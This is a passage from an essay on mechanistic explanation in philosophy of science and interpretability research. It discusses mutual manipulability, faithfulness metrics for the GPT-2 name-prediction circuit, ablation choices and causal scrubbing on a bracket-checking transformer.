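Craver accepted that the test needed repair. In 2021, Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, redescribed the whole as a process that runs from an input to an output. Experimenters no longer have to intervene on the whole, only on its input. One of their examples is a roundworm that backs away when someone taps its head. Four conditions are together enough to show that a particular touch neuron belongs to the mechanism:

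- if we block the neuron and tap the head, the worm's retreat fails or changes;
- if we stimulate the neuron, the worm retreats;
- if we tap the head and the worm retreats, the neuron fires;
- the activity that we block or stimulate is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity that a tap produces.

The last condition excludes cases where the changes a stimulus causes in the neuron are not the changes that produce the effect. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can make it fire so fast that it dies, but brushing never makes it fire that fast. The neuron's firing rate is therefore not a step between a brush and the cell's death. Craver and colleagues conclude that if all four conditions hold, the neuron lies causally between the tap and the retreat, which in their view is what it means to be part of the mechanism.

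Blocking, stimulating and recording experiments have counterparts in a language model. A researcher can ablate a head, patch in its signal from another input, and record what it does when the model runs normally. The matching condition requires patched signals to resemble those the head produces on real text. Zero ablation may violate this condition, and so may amplifying a signal far beyond its usual size.

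However, a part can meet all four conditions without carrying a signal from input to output. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, construct a system with two routes from input to output and place the supposed part on one of them. The input affects the part only under one background condition, and the part affects the output only under two others. If we test each link under a condition where it holds, we find both, even though no influence can travel along the whole route. They recommend keeping the background constant and blocking the other route, then checking whether the input still changes the output.

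This could easily happen in a neural network, where the background includes the rest of the prompt. A head might pick up the subject's number only in short sentences and influence the verb only in long ones. Averages over a mixed set of sentences would show both effects. To find out whether the head transmits the number, a researcher has to test both links on the same sentence.

### Quarter-neurons

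Franklin-Hall's main complaint is that tests like these do nothing to ensure that we divide a system into sensible parts. She describes a neuron as four large slabs, each covering a quarter of the distance from the branches that receive signals to the end of the axon. A chemical signal changes the state of the first slab, which changes the second, and so on until the last slab releases chemicals. No biologist would accept this description as an explanation, even though it is true and each step causes the next.

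Quarter-neurons easily pass the mutual manipulability test. If we change one slab, the neuron may stop responding, and if we stimulate the neuron, all four slabs change. Craver also wants parts to have stable properties and to be detectable in several independent ways. Franklin-Hall replies that ordinary instruments can measure a slab's properties, and that its relevant properties are as stable as the behaviour we want to explain. The 2021 conditions don't exclude the slabs either, since we can block, stimulate and record from a slab just as we can with a single cell.

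The equivalent for a 32-layer transformer is four blocks of eight layers. Each block depends on the one before it, and damage to any of them can change the output. Together they make up the whole network, so their faithfulness is 1. The explanation also looks far simpler than a circuit of 200 neurons because it has only four parts. Counting parts is a poor measure of simplicity unless we also limit how much each part can contain.

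We could insist on the parts that scientists already use, such as channels in biology or attention heads in interpretability. Franklin-Hall thinks this merely reports what scientists do and doesn't explain why their choices are good. Her objection is strong against mutual manipulability as a complete theory of explanation, but the test is still useful once researchers have chosen a set of parts for other reasons, because they still need to know which ones contribute to a behaviour.

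### How much detail to include

Many mechanists prefer to stop one level below the phenomenon. They would explain the impulse by channels and ion flows, and treat how a channel works as a separate question. Franklin-Hall points out that to find the level just below, we first have to know which things are genuine parts, which is the problem the quarter-neurons exposed. Mechanists also have to say why opening the black box improves the explanation but continuing down towards the atoms doesn't.

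Craver wrote in 2007 that a good explanation describes all and only the relevant parts, activities and organisational features. Critics often took mechanists to believe that more detail is always better. Craver and David Kaplan replied in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that only relevant details count, and that what is relevant depends on a contrast. To explain why an axon fired rather than stayed at rest, we may need to know only that enough sodium channels opened. To explain why the spike lasted one millisecond rather than two, we also need to know how fast they closed. Siegel and Craver add that a model can explain something while omitting most of the mechanism, provided that it reveals some of it.

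This norm of completeness requires us to include whatever is relevant but gives no procedure for recognising it. Michael Strevens offered one in his 2008 book *Depth*. We start with a true causal model that is detailed enough for the effect to follow from it. Then we remove details, or make them less exact, for as long as the effect still follows. Whatever we can't remove made a difference to the effect.

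An explanation of the nerve impulse could start with the position of every ion. We can replace the positions with concentrations, and the exact number of sodium channels with a minimum number, and the description still implies that the axon fires. If we leave out the sodium channels, it no longer does, so we keep them. This procedure finds a suitable level of detail without a prior theory of levels, because we stop when removing more would mean the description no longer implies the effect. In this respect it resembles the search for a proportional cause.

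Without a further restriction, though, the procedure would let us replace the whole description with "the axon was in some state that leads to a spike", since the spike would still follow. Strevens therefore requires the remaining description to be cohesive, meaning that the different ways of satisfying it must be causally similar. This rules out a miscellaneous list of triggers, but someone has to judge how much similarity is enough.

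Strevens removes details from a description and leaves the axon itself unchanged. A search that deletes edges from a network until the behaviour disappears is similar, but zero ablation removes a component's signal from the network itself. Resample ablation is closer to Strevens's procedure because it tests whether the effect depends on which of its normal values a component takes. If any normal value produces the effect, the explanation can omit the exact value.

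### Blood supply and other background conditions

The brain stops working without blood, but few people would list the blood supply as part of the mechanism for doing arithmetic. Mutual manipulability doesn't easily exclude it, because cutting off the supply stops the arithmetic, and doing arithmetic increases blood flow to the brain regions involved. Craver used a gentler intervention, preventing only the increase in blood flow. People can still perform the task, so he concluded that the increase is not part of the mechanism. That seems right about the increase, but the argument doesn't exclude the ordinary supply, because people can't do the task without it.

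Under the 2021 conditions, the blood supply fails the stimulation experiment, because pumping more blood into someone's brain won't make them add two numbers. But Craver and colleagues don't treat failing an experiment as proof that something is not a part. They want to count both kidneys as parts of the mechanism that regulates blood concentration, even though removing one may have no effect because the other compensates. They also want to count a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals. The bicycle won't work without the bracket, but stimulating the bracket won't drive the bicycle forward.

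Baumgartner and Casini object that pedalling has no effect on the bracket, so the bracket can't lie causally between the pedalling and the motion. If we count the bracket anyway because the bicycle needs it, we have to count gravity and the oxygen in the air for the same reason. We could restrict the mechanism to parts of the bicycle, but the 2021 version dropped the requirement that a mechanism belong to a larger object. For the nerve impulse, a similar restriction to parts of the body wouldn't exclude the blood supply.

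On Strevens's procedure, which parts belong to a mechanism depends on the effect being explained. A squid axon can keep firing for some time after its energy supply fails, because the differences in ion concentration run down slowly. Once we have stated the concentrations, we can therefore leave the energy supply out of an explanation of a single impulse, but not out of an explanation of how the axon keeps firing indefinitely.

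We can also use Woodward's notion of specificity to classify blood supply as a background condition. A person needs it to reach any answer, and it affects nearly everything the brain does, but it gives so little control over which answer the person reaches that no adjustment of it will change the answer from 12 to 13.

Now suppose an early MLP layer in a language model adds the same large signal whatever the text, and later layers malfunction without it. Zero ablation of this layer ruins verb agreement along with everything else, so the layer will appear in every circuit found this way. Resample ablation excludes it from the verb-agreement circuit, because its signal is the same for "The parents" and "The parent". Both results are correct, since the layer helps to explain why the model produces sensible text at all, but not why it outputs *are* rather than *is*.

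A shared component whose signal varies is harder to classify. An early layer might join fragments of words into whole words, and the subject's number might reach later layers only through it. That layer would pass all the tests for agreement and for most other tasks. It belongs to the agreement mechanism just as sodium channels belong to the mechanism of every thought, but naming it tells us little about agreement in particular. Researchers can detect this by ablating the layer and comparing the damage to agreement with the damage to unrelated tasks.

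### Mechanisms in interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this literature to define mechanistic interpretability. They say the field produces explanations that are model-level (about the network itself), ontic (referring to things that really exist in the network), causal-mechanistic (tracing how causes inside the network lead to the output) and falsifiable (could turn out to be wrong).

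They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's, so that the activations it predicts at each layer are close to the real ones. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations would do well on the first standard for an axon's voltage, but they would meet a similar version of the second only if m, h and n corresponded to something in the membrane.

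Explanatory faithfulness is harder to achieve, but a trivial explanation can still have it, since a copy of the entire network matches every activation at every layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly answer this problem by proposing that explanations should also compress what they explain. They add that compression isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. We still need to know what kind of compression an explanation needs.

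Some researchers believe that every network has an ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned, and they argue that this explanation is unique. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true way to divide up a network. In biology, mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a single step in an explanation of a reflex, and it can itself be explained by the opening of ion channels. Neither level is more real than the other, and which one is useful depends on what researchers want to know.

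The disagreement affects how researchers interpret feature splitting in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features chosen from a large set. Depending on its settings, it may find one broad feature or several narrower ones in the same activations. If there is one correct set of features, this splitting is a sign that the method has not found it yet. Williams and colleagues suggest that both sets may be legitimate, and that we should judge them by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

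They also think researchers should study behaviour more closely before looking inside a model. Unusual inputs and patterns of error can show which algorithms are plausible and what exactly needs explaining. For example, a model that gets verb agreement wrong whenever another noun comes between the subject and the verb probably uses a different procedure from one that fails only on very long sentences.

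Williams and colleagues' view fits the nerve impulse better, since accounts in terms of ion flows and channel proteins can both be correct. A stated purpose keeps the view from being too permissive, because it excludes many possible divisions. For example, someone who wants to correct a model's agreement errors without harming its other abilities would get almost no help from an explanation that divides the model into four blocks of eight layers, because each block contributes to nearly everything the model does.

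## The name-prediction circuit in GPT-2: faithfulness at a fixed size

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts *Mary*. OpenAI released this language model in 2019, and it has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the behaviour to 26 of these heads and gave each a role. Researchers have since retested this circuit more than any other in a language model. Their results show that we may learn little from a faithfulness score, even when we compare only circuits of the same size.

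### How the circuit works

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 between the correct name and the repeated one, and it preferred the correct name 99.3 per cent of the time. A three-step algorithm is enough to solve the task:

1. find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John);
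2. discard any name that appears twice;
3. output the name that remains.

Each step has its own group of heads. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", where they attend to the first "John" and record its position. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") act at the last word and use this record to steer the name mover heads away from John. The name movers copy whichever earlier name they attend to, which is now Mary.

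Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backwards from the output. They looked first for heads with a strong direct effect on it, then for heads that influenced those, and so on. They measured these effects with path patching, which replaces a head's signal only along chosen routes, here with its signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names. They also checked the roles separately. For example, they calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

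The circuit has four more groups. Previous token heads and induction heads together provide a second way of detecting the repeated name. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Backup name movers take over if the ordinary ones stop working.

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as 1.1 per cent of the model, but that is the share of pairs of a head and a token position. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18 per cent. They left every MLP running in all their tests. The model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled, so the circuit depends on a large part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover.

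### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F be the average logit difference when only certain heads are running. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit without a set of heads K. Wang and colleagues disabled heads by mean ablation, averaging over sentences with three different names from the same template. This removes the information about which name is repeated but preserves the grammar. They proposed three criteria:

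- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: for every set K of heads in C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.
- Minimality: for every head v in C, there is some set K of other heads in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same set of heads, K, is removed from both. If K is empty, completeness reduces to faithfulness.

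Wang and colleagues explain the criteria with a model that has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough. Suppose this model scores 4 if at least one route works and 0 otherwise, and also has some heads that do nothing.

| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 4 | yes |
| route 1 | 0 | 4 | yes |
| routes 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | yes |
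| whole model | 0 | 0 | no |

Faithfulness excludes the empty circuit. Completeness excludes route 1 alone, because removing that route leaves the circuit empty while the model can still use route 2. The whole model passes faithfulness and completeness perfectly, and only minimality excludes it. The two routes together pass minimality because a head in route 1 becomes essential once K includes all of route 2.

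Minimality is a lenient test because a researcher can choose a different K for each head and set the minimum effect size. If every head in a network had some effect after the right combination of ablations, the whole network would pass.

The actual IOI circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it recovered 87 per cent of the model's score. Every head had an effect of at least 1 per cent of that score for some choice of K. Completeness was the hardest test. Wang and colleagues couldn't try every K, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random sets and whole groups of heads produced only small gaps. But a greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's score.

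"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, probably partly because the negative heads lower the score. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness and size would choose the simpler circuit. But removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was much less complete than the full circuit, although the greedy search found similarly large completeness gaps in both.

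### How backup heads hide causes

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, they expected the behaviour to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Backup heads had taken over, and the researchers added the eight with the largest effects to the circuit. Half of these already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while the rest copied both names or only the subject. Wang and colleagues suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the network learns to work without them.

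In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) compares backup heads to a standard problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment, either one alone would have broken the bottle, so neither seems to be a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock hits first, her throw preempts Billy's, and she broke the bottle even though it would have broken without her. The name movers are like Suzy and the backup heads like Billy.

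A search that disables one component at a time will miss the backup heads because disabling one has little effect while the name movers work. If the backups compensate fully, the search will miss the name movers too. Wang and colleagues found the name movers because path patching changed only their direct effect on the output and held the other heads' signals fixed, so the backups couldn't respond.

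Researchers can uncover preemption by disabling the components they have already found and searching again. Overdetermination is harder to detect. Mueller imagines two neurons that can each push a third close to its maximum. Removing either one alone makes almost no difference, so researchers who test one neuron at a time would miss both. Mueller recommends searching over sets of components, and injecting a strong signal into an inactive component to see whether the behaviour appears.

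Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components usually add up, so each component has a measurable share of the total. But if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablating one component at a time will miss those kinds more often.

Whether backup heads belong in an explanation depends on what we want to know. The name movers explain most of how GPT-2 writes *Mary* on an ordinary run, but we need the backups to explain what would happen if the name movers failed. A circuit is complete only if we can use it to answer what-if questions like this one.

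### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit with other reasonable settings and got faithfulness scores ranging from below 0 to above 100 per cent. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score considerably. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and using more sentences to calculate the mean raised the score. The version that best matched the proposed circuit, with specific edges at specific token positions, had a median score well over 100 per cent.

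The faithfulness score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.5 and 1. Both averages are 2.25, so faithfulness is 100 per cent. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 87.5 and 200, which average to about 144. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave a higher score for the real circuit.

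They used a tiny artificial model to show that the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. The model was built with Tracr, which compiles a program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know the algorithm in advance. It calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter *x*. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this signal with an identical one, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation erases the signal, so the circuit has to include the connection.

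Both answers are right, as they were for the MLP layer that adds the same signal to every text. A researcher should therefore first choose which two cases to contrast, then choose an ablation that preserves what they have in common.

### What agreement on a single input can show

Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit's score varied widely between prompts, reaching tens of thousands of per cent on a few. They worried that the circuit matched the model on average only because very high scores balanced very low ones.

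Wu and colleagues studied this variation and argue that the most extreme scores come from the formula. They measure unfaithfulness, or how far the faithfulness ratio is from 1. For one verb-agreement sentence, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 when they allowed more edges. Adding important edges is unlikely to have made the circuit 300 times worse.

The ratio divides by the size of the full model's effect, which is close to zero for some sentences. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20, even though the effects differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that sentences with small effects tended to have the worst ratios but the smallest absolute differences. On these sentences, the effect was also spread over more edges, so a circuit of a given size captured less of it.

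A terrible score on one input is therefore weak evidence against a circuit, and we can't compare scores across inputs to find out where the circuit works best. A good score on one input is also weak evidence for the circuit, because the effects of missing edges may happen to cancel out. That could explain why the 31-edge circuit looked better than larger ones. Single-input scores are more useful for tracking how the match improves as a circuit grows. Wu and colleagues suggest giving each circuit size the worst score found at that size or any larger size, so that a lucky match doesn't count.

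This doesn't fully answer Miller and colleagues' concern. Even the middle half of the IOI scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few tiny denominators can't explain. Researchers could separate the two problems by reporting the absolute difference for each prompt as well as the ratio.

### Comparison with random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared the IOI circuit with random ones. They built 100 random circuits, adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reached a chosen size. A proposed circuit passed if the test showed it was more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits. The IOI circuit passed even when the random circuits contained 90 per cent of the model's edges.

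It is easy for a circuit to be more faithful than random circuits of the same size. Suppose a behaviour requires 50 particular edges, and a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 0.9. The chance that it includes all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so almost every random circuit lacks at least one required edge. In one experiment, *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) found that random circuits of the same size as discovered ones had a faithfulness of about 0 on all seven behaviours. In the same study, different search methods found IOI circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.9 that had anywhere from 211 to 1,500 edges. All of these would probably beat random circuits of their own size, so the comparison doesn't help us choose between good circuits.

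Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests. The IOI circuit failed all of them, and only artificial circuits compiled with Tracr passed all three.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. It doesn't account for the size of the difference, so a circuit that always scores slightly lower than the model fails, while one that scores far higher half the time and far lower the other half passes. The independence test disables the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are still statistically related to the full model's. A circuit passes either test if the data show no clear problem, which is more likely with a small sample. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real problem.

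Their minimality test compares the effect of removing one edge from the circuit with the effect of removing an edge from a randomly added path. They could remove about 20 per cent of the IOI circuit's edges without much loss of faithfulness. This test is stricter than Wang and colleagues' version because it never disables the backups first. In the model with two identical routes, every edge would look unnecessary, even though the two routes together are the correct circuit. A circuit may therefore fail this test because it includes redundant causes that the model does have.

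Under resample ablation, disabling the IOI circuit did more damage than disabling the entire model. When we replace every signal with its value from another prompt, the model behaves as it would on that prompt, but replacing only the circuit's signals leaves the network with a mixture of signals from two prompts, which would never occur in normal use.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

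A faithfulness test also creates a mixture, since the circuit receives altered signals from the rest of the network. Geng, Zhang and colleagues call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026). They examine whether it can give a better faithfulness score to the worse of two circuits with the same number of components.

They gave each circuit two scores:

- F measures faithfulness on 100 validation prompts. It is the negative of the average KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's probabilities for the next token. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 if they are identical, so a higher F is better.
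- Q measures behaviour on 100 separate test prompts. It is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including the model's mistakes.

Faithfulness misranks a pair of circuits if the one with the higher Q has the lower F. Geng and colleagues calculated F under resample, mean and zero ablation. They always calculated Q under resample ablation, using signals from three other prompts for each test prompt.

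Their first experiment didn't involve any search for circuits. They took published circuits and replaced between one component and 75 per cent of them with components from outside, without changing the circuit's size. They did this for four behaviours:

- IOI;
- Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year;
- Docstring, in which a small transformer predicts the next variable name in Python documentation;
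- Acronym, in which GPT-2 small predicts the letters of an acronym.

For Greater-Than, Q is the share of predicted years that are late enough, whether or not they match the model's predictions. The table shows Geng and colleagues' figures for the percentage of pairs of edited circuits that faithfulness misranked.

| Behaviour | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
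| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

Under zero ablation, choosing between two Greater-Than circuits by faithfulness was slightly worse than chance. When the choice was wrong, the chosen circuit's Q was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other's. Mean ablation led to few wrong choices for Greater-Than but many for IOI. When 5 per cent of the IOI circuit's edges were replaced, 25 of the 30 edited circuits were ranked incorrectly against the original.

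Geng and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten small models with known mechanisms. They found misrankings in all ten, including under resample ablation.

### Misranking among discovered circuits

The second experiment used circuits from four automated search methods. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the importance of edges from gradients, ACDC removes edges one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per behaviour and made every circuit the same size as the published one. They compared pairs of circuits found by the same method for the same behaviour. Across the four behaviours, faithfulness under resample ablation misranked 13.2 per cent of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9 per cent for EAP, 20.6 per cent for ACDC and 24.4 per cent for EAP-IG. Two other faithfulness measures, based on differences in logits and probabilities, misranked similar shares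 overall.

Most of these mistakes had little practical effect. Among the 959 misranked pairs, the median difference in Q was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 pairs differed by 5 points or more. For a task with one answer per prompt, 100 prompts and three sets of replacement signals produce 300 answers, so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. A new set of test prompts might well reverse the order of some of these pairs. The evidence is stronger for zero ablation, which misranked 41.2 per cent of pairs. In 506 of those 2,192 misranked pairs, Q differed by at least 5 points.

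To test whether context distortion caused the misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs, half of them from resample ablation. Each pair differed in Q by at least 0.5 points and was misranked on both the validation and the test prompts. They then restored some of the signals outside the circuits to their values in the intact model and recalculated F. They tried up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair, and counted a selection only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They found such a selection for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the available groups of connections was enough.

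The restored signals clearly affect which circuit looks more faithful. But 50 attempts is a lot when a ranking has only two possible outcomes. A useful control would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how often it reverses them. The restored signals may also provide information that neither circuit can compute, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. If we restored every signal, both circuits would become the whole model and score perfectly. The selected cases weren't a random sample, so we can't conclude that 96 per cent of all misrankings are reversible.

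### The limits of the yardstick

Q is also measured with the circuit running in a resampled network, so context distortion can affect it. When F uses resample ablation as well, the two scores differ only in their prompts and in what they count. F compares entire probability distributions, while Q compares only the final answers. Suppose one circuit gets every probability slightly wrong without changing an answer, while another is almost exact but gives the wrong answer on two prompts where the leading answers are nearly tied. Q ranks the first higher and F may rank the second higher, and it isn't obvious which better describes the mechanism.

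The rates of 13.2 to 24.4 per cent therefore show that two reasonable measures often disagree about similar circuits. They don't show that context distortion caused the disagreement, since the distortion affects both measures. The restoration experiment shows that changing the context can change F's preference, but it doesn't show that Q's preference was right.

Under mean and zero ablation, F and Q do use different contexts. Treating their disagreements as mistakes assumes that resample ablation is the better standard. Geng and colleagues have some evidence for this, since the known mechanisms in the ten small models had Q scores between 97.3 and 100 per cent, and Q generally fell as they replaced more of a circuit. But the published Docstring circuit scored only 34 per cent, so either that circuit is badly incomplete or Q is a poor test of it. A high Q doesn't prove that a circuit is the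 model's mechanism either, since a different circuit could produce the same answers, and the whole model always scores 100 per cent.

A better ablation can't remove this difficulty entirely. If the rest of the network runs normally, the output is the full model's output no matter which circuit we propose, so we have to disturb the rest to test the circuit alone. We can avoid the problem by using a circuit to predict how the intact model will behave on new inputs.

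Wang and colleagues made a prediction of this kind. If GPT-2 finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. They added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something to Mary. The model then predicted the wrong name over the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent.

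Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. Still, the explanation "the whole network produces the name" gives no reason to expect that mentioning Mary again would hurt the prediction more than mentioning John again. The result also shows that the three-step algorithm is incomplete. A model that discarded every repeated name would have no basis for choosing between Mary and John, yet GPT-2 preferred the correct name more than three-quarters of the time.

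## The bracket checker: testing a hypothesis by swapping what it calls equivalent

Most of the tests on the name-prediction circuit show which heads GPT-2 needs, not whether each head does the job the explanation gives it. If a head records only the position of a repeated name, swapping in its signal from any other sentence with the repeat in the same place should work just as well. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps systematically. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced it in December 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*, a post on the Alignment Forum. They tried it on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced.

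### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

A researcher first writes a hypothesis in three parts: a graph of the network, a simpler graph whose nodes compute features people can understand, and a list of which nodes match. The researcher has to say where the network computes each feature, but not how the activations represent it.

In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, the input is three numbers. The hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second number, node D combines their results, and node C doesn't matter. If this is right, when the network runs on 5, 6, 7, we can replace A's activation with its activation on 8, 0, 4, because both inputs start with a number greater than 3. We can replace C's activation with its activation on any input.

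The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can at once:

1. Pick a reference input at random and note its correct answer.
2. Work backwards from the output. For each node that matters, pick a random input that has the same value of the claimed feature as the input chosen for the node it feeds into.
3. For anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, use a random input.
4. Run the network on this mixture and compare its output with the correct answer for the reference input.
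5. Repeat many times and average the loss, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability.

The result is usually a percentage of loss recovered, where 100 per cent is the network's normal loss and 0 is its loss when we shuffle the correct answers among the inputs. Each swap tests what Woodward calls conditional irrelevance, which means that once we fix the claimed feature, other differences between inputs should have no effect.

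### Why a perfect score can mean nothing

Suppose a model always chooses the right verb after "the parent", "the parents", "the cousin" and "the cousins". We can test several hypotheses about what its choice depends on. The third column gives our freedom of choice, in bits.

| What matters | What may replace "the parents" | Bits | Accuracy after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | only itself | 0 | 100% |
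| singular or plural | itself, "the cousins" | 1 | 100% |
| parent or cousin | itself, "the parent" | 1 | 50% |
| nothing | all four | 2 | 50% |

Under the hypothesis that everything matters, no two inputs are equivalent. We can't swap anything, so the model keeps its full performance, just as the whole-model circuit does. The singular-or-plural hypothesis also scores 100 per cent, but it allows swaps, so it could have failed, as the parent-or-cousin hypothesis did. The more swaps a hypothesis allows, the stronger the evidence when it passes.

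A hypothesis also allows more swaps if it divides the computation among more components, because we can then draw a separate input for each one. We must also decide whether components that supposedly don't matter should take all their activations from one random input or from several. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* explains that separate draws make a hypothesis more specific because they permit strictly more swaps. *Causal Scrubbing* prefers specific explanations, other things being equal, but offers no measure of specificity.

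The method tests only the result a node computes, not the steps inside the node. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), a study of networks with known algorithms, notes that "this part sorts a list" is equally true of quicksort and mergesort, two different sorting procedures. To tell them apart, a researcher has to split the node into steps. The method worked well when the hypothesis contained steps. On a graph that adds four digits, the study tested all 24 orders in which the digits could be added. Orders equivalent to the real one had essentially no loss, and orders that got more of the steps wrong had a higher loss.

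### What the bracket checker computes

The bracket checker has three layers with two attention heads each. It reads up to 40 brackets and classifies them as balanced or unbalanced. On randomly generated strings, about 26 per cent of them balanced, it is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

One way to solve the task is to read from right to left, adding 1 to a running depth for each closing bracket and subtracting 1 for each opening bracket. In a balanced string, the depth ends at 0 and never falls below 0. The string `())(` ends at 0 but isn't balanced, because its depth drops to −1 at the first step.

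Based on earlier work, the Redwood team believed that the network uses proportions instead of a running depth. An "averaging head" in the first layer calculates the share of opening brackets among all brackets from each position to the end. MLPs turn these shares into test results. Two "count heads" in later layers then pass on whether the whole string has equal numbers of both brackets, and a "depth head" in the last layer checks that the depth is never negative.

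The team tested this account in stages, using 2,000 scrubbed inputs for each version.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the network as a whole detects balanced strings | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| count heads check for equal numbers, depth head checks depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| count heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
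| the same, plus where the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| count heads as in the 93% version, plus a separate depth check at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| the same, with a more accurate formula for the averaging head | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| sources for the count heads and the improved depth check together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| nothing matters | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The whole-network hypothesis allows us to swap the network's answers to two balanced strings. This only changes which string gets which answer, so the average loss stays the same and the hypothesis gets a perfect score, even though it includes no claims about any part of the network.

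The score rose when the team corrected a feature in their hypothesis. They had noticed that one count head treated strings such as `)(()` as unbalanced, even though these have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Adding a check on the first bracket halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. The team couldn't have inferred from the original score of 88 per cent that a better feature existed, because the two features usually agree, so most of the swaps allowed by the wrong one were harmless.

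Adding detail to the hypothesis mostly lowered its score. To test whether the depth head checks each position separately, the team drew a different string for every position. One misleading draw can be enough to make the network answer "unbalanced", and the score fell to 77 per cent. It rose to 84 per cent when they accounted for the averaging head also paying some attention to earlier brackets. The full hypothesis, which mixes activations from up to 51 strings in one run, scored 72 per cent. It may still reflect more understanding than a hypothesis that scored 88 per cent but left out how the heads get their information.

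### How good is 72 per cent?

The percentages look better than they should because the team's scale sets zero at a very poor baseline. The network is very confident, so shuffling the correct answers produces a loss of 4.30, which counts as zero per cent recovered. Always giving a 26 per cent chance of "balanced", without looking at the brackets, would produce a loss of only 0.573. That counts as 87 per cent recovered, well above the full hypothesis's score.

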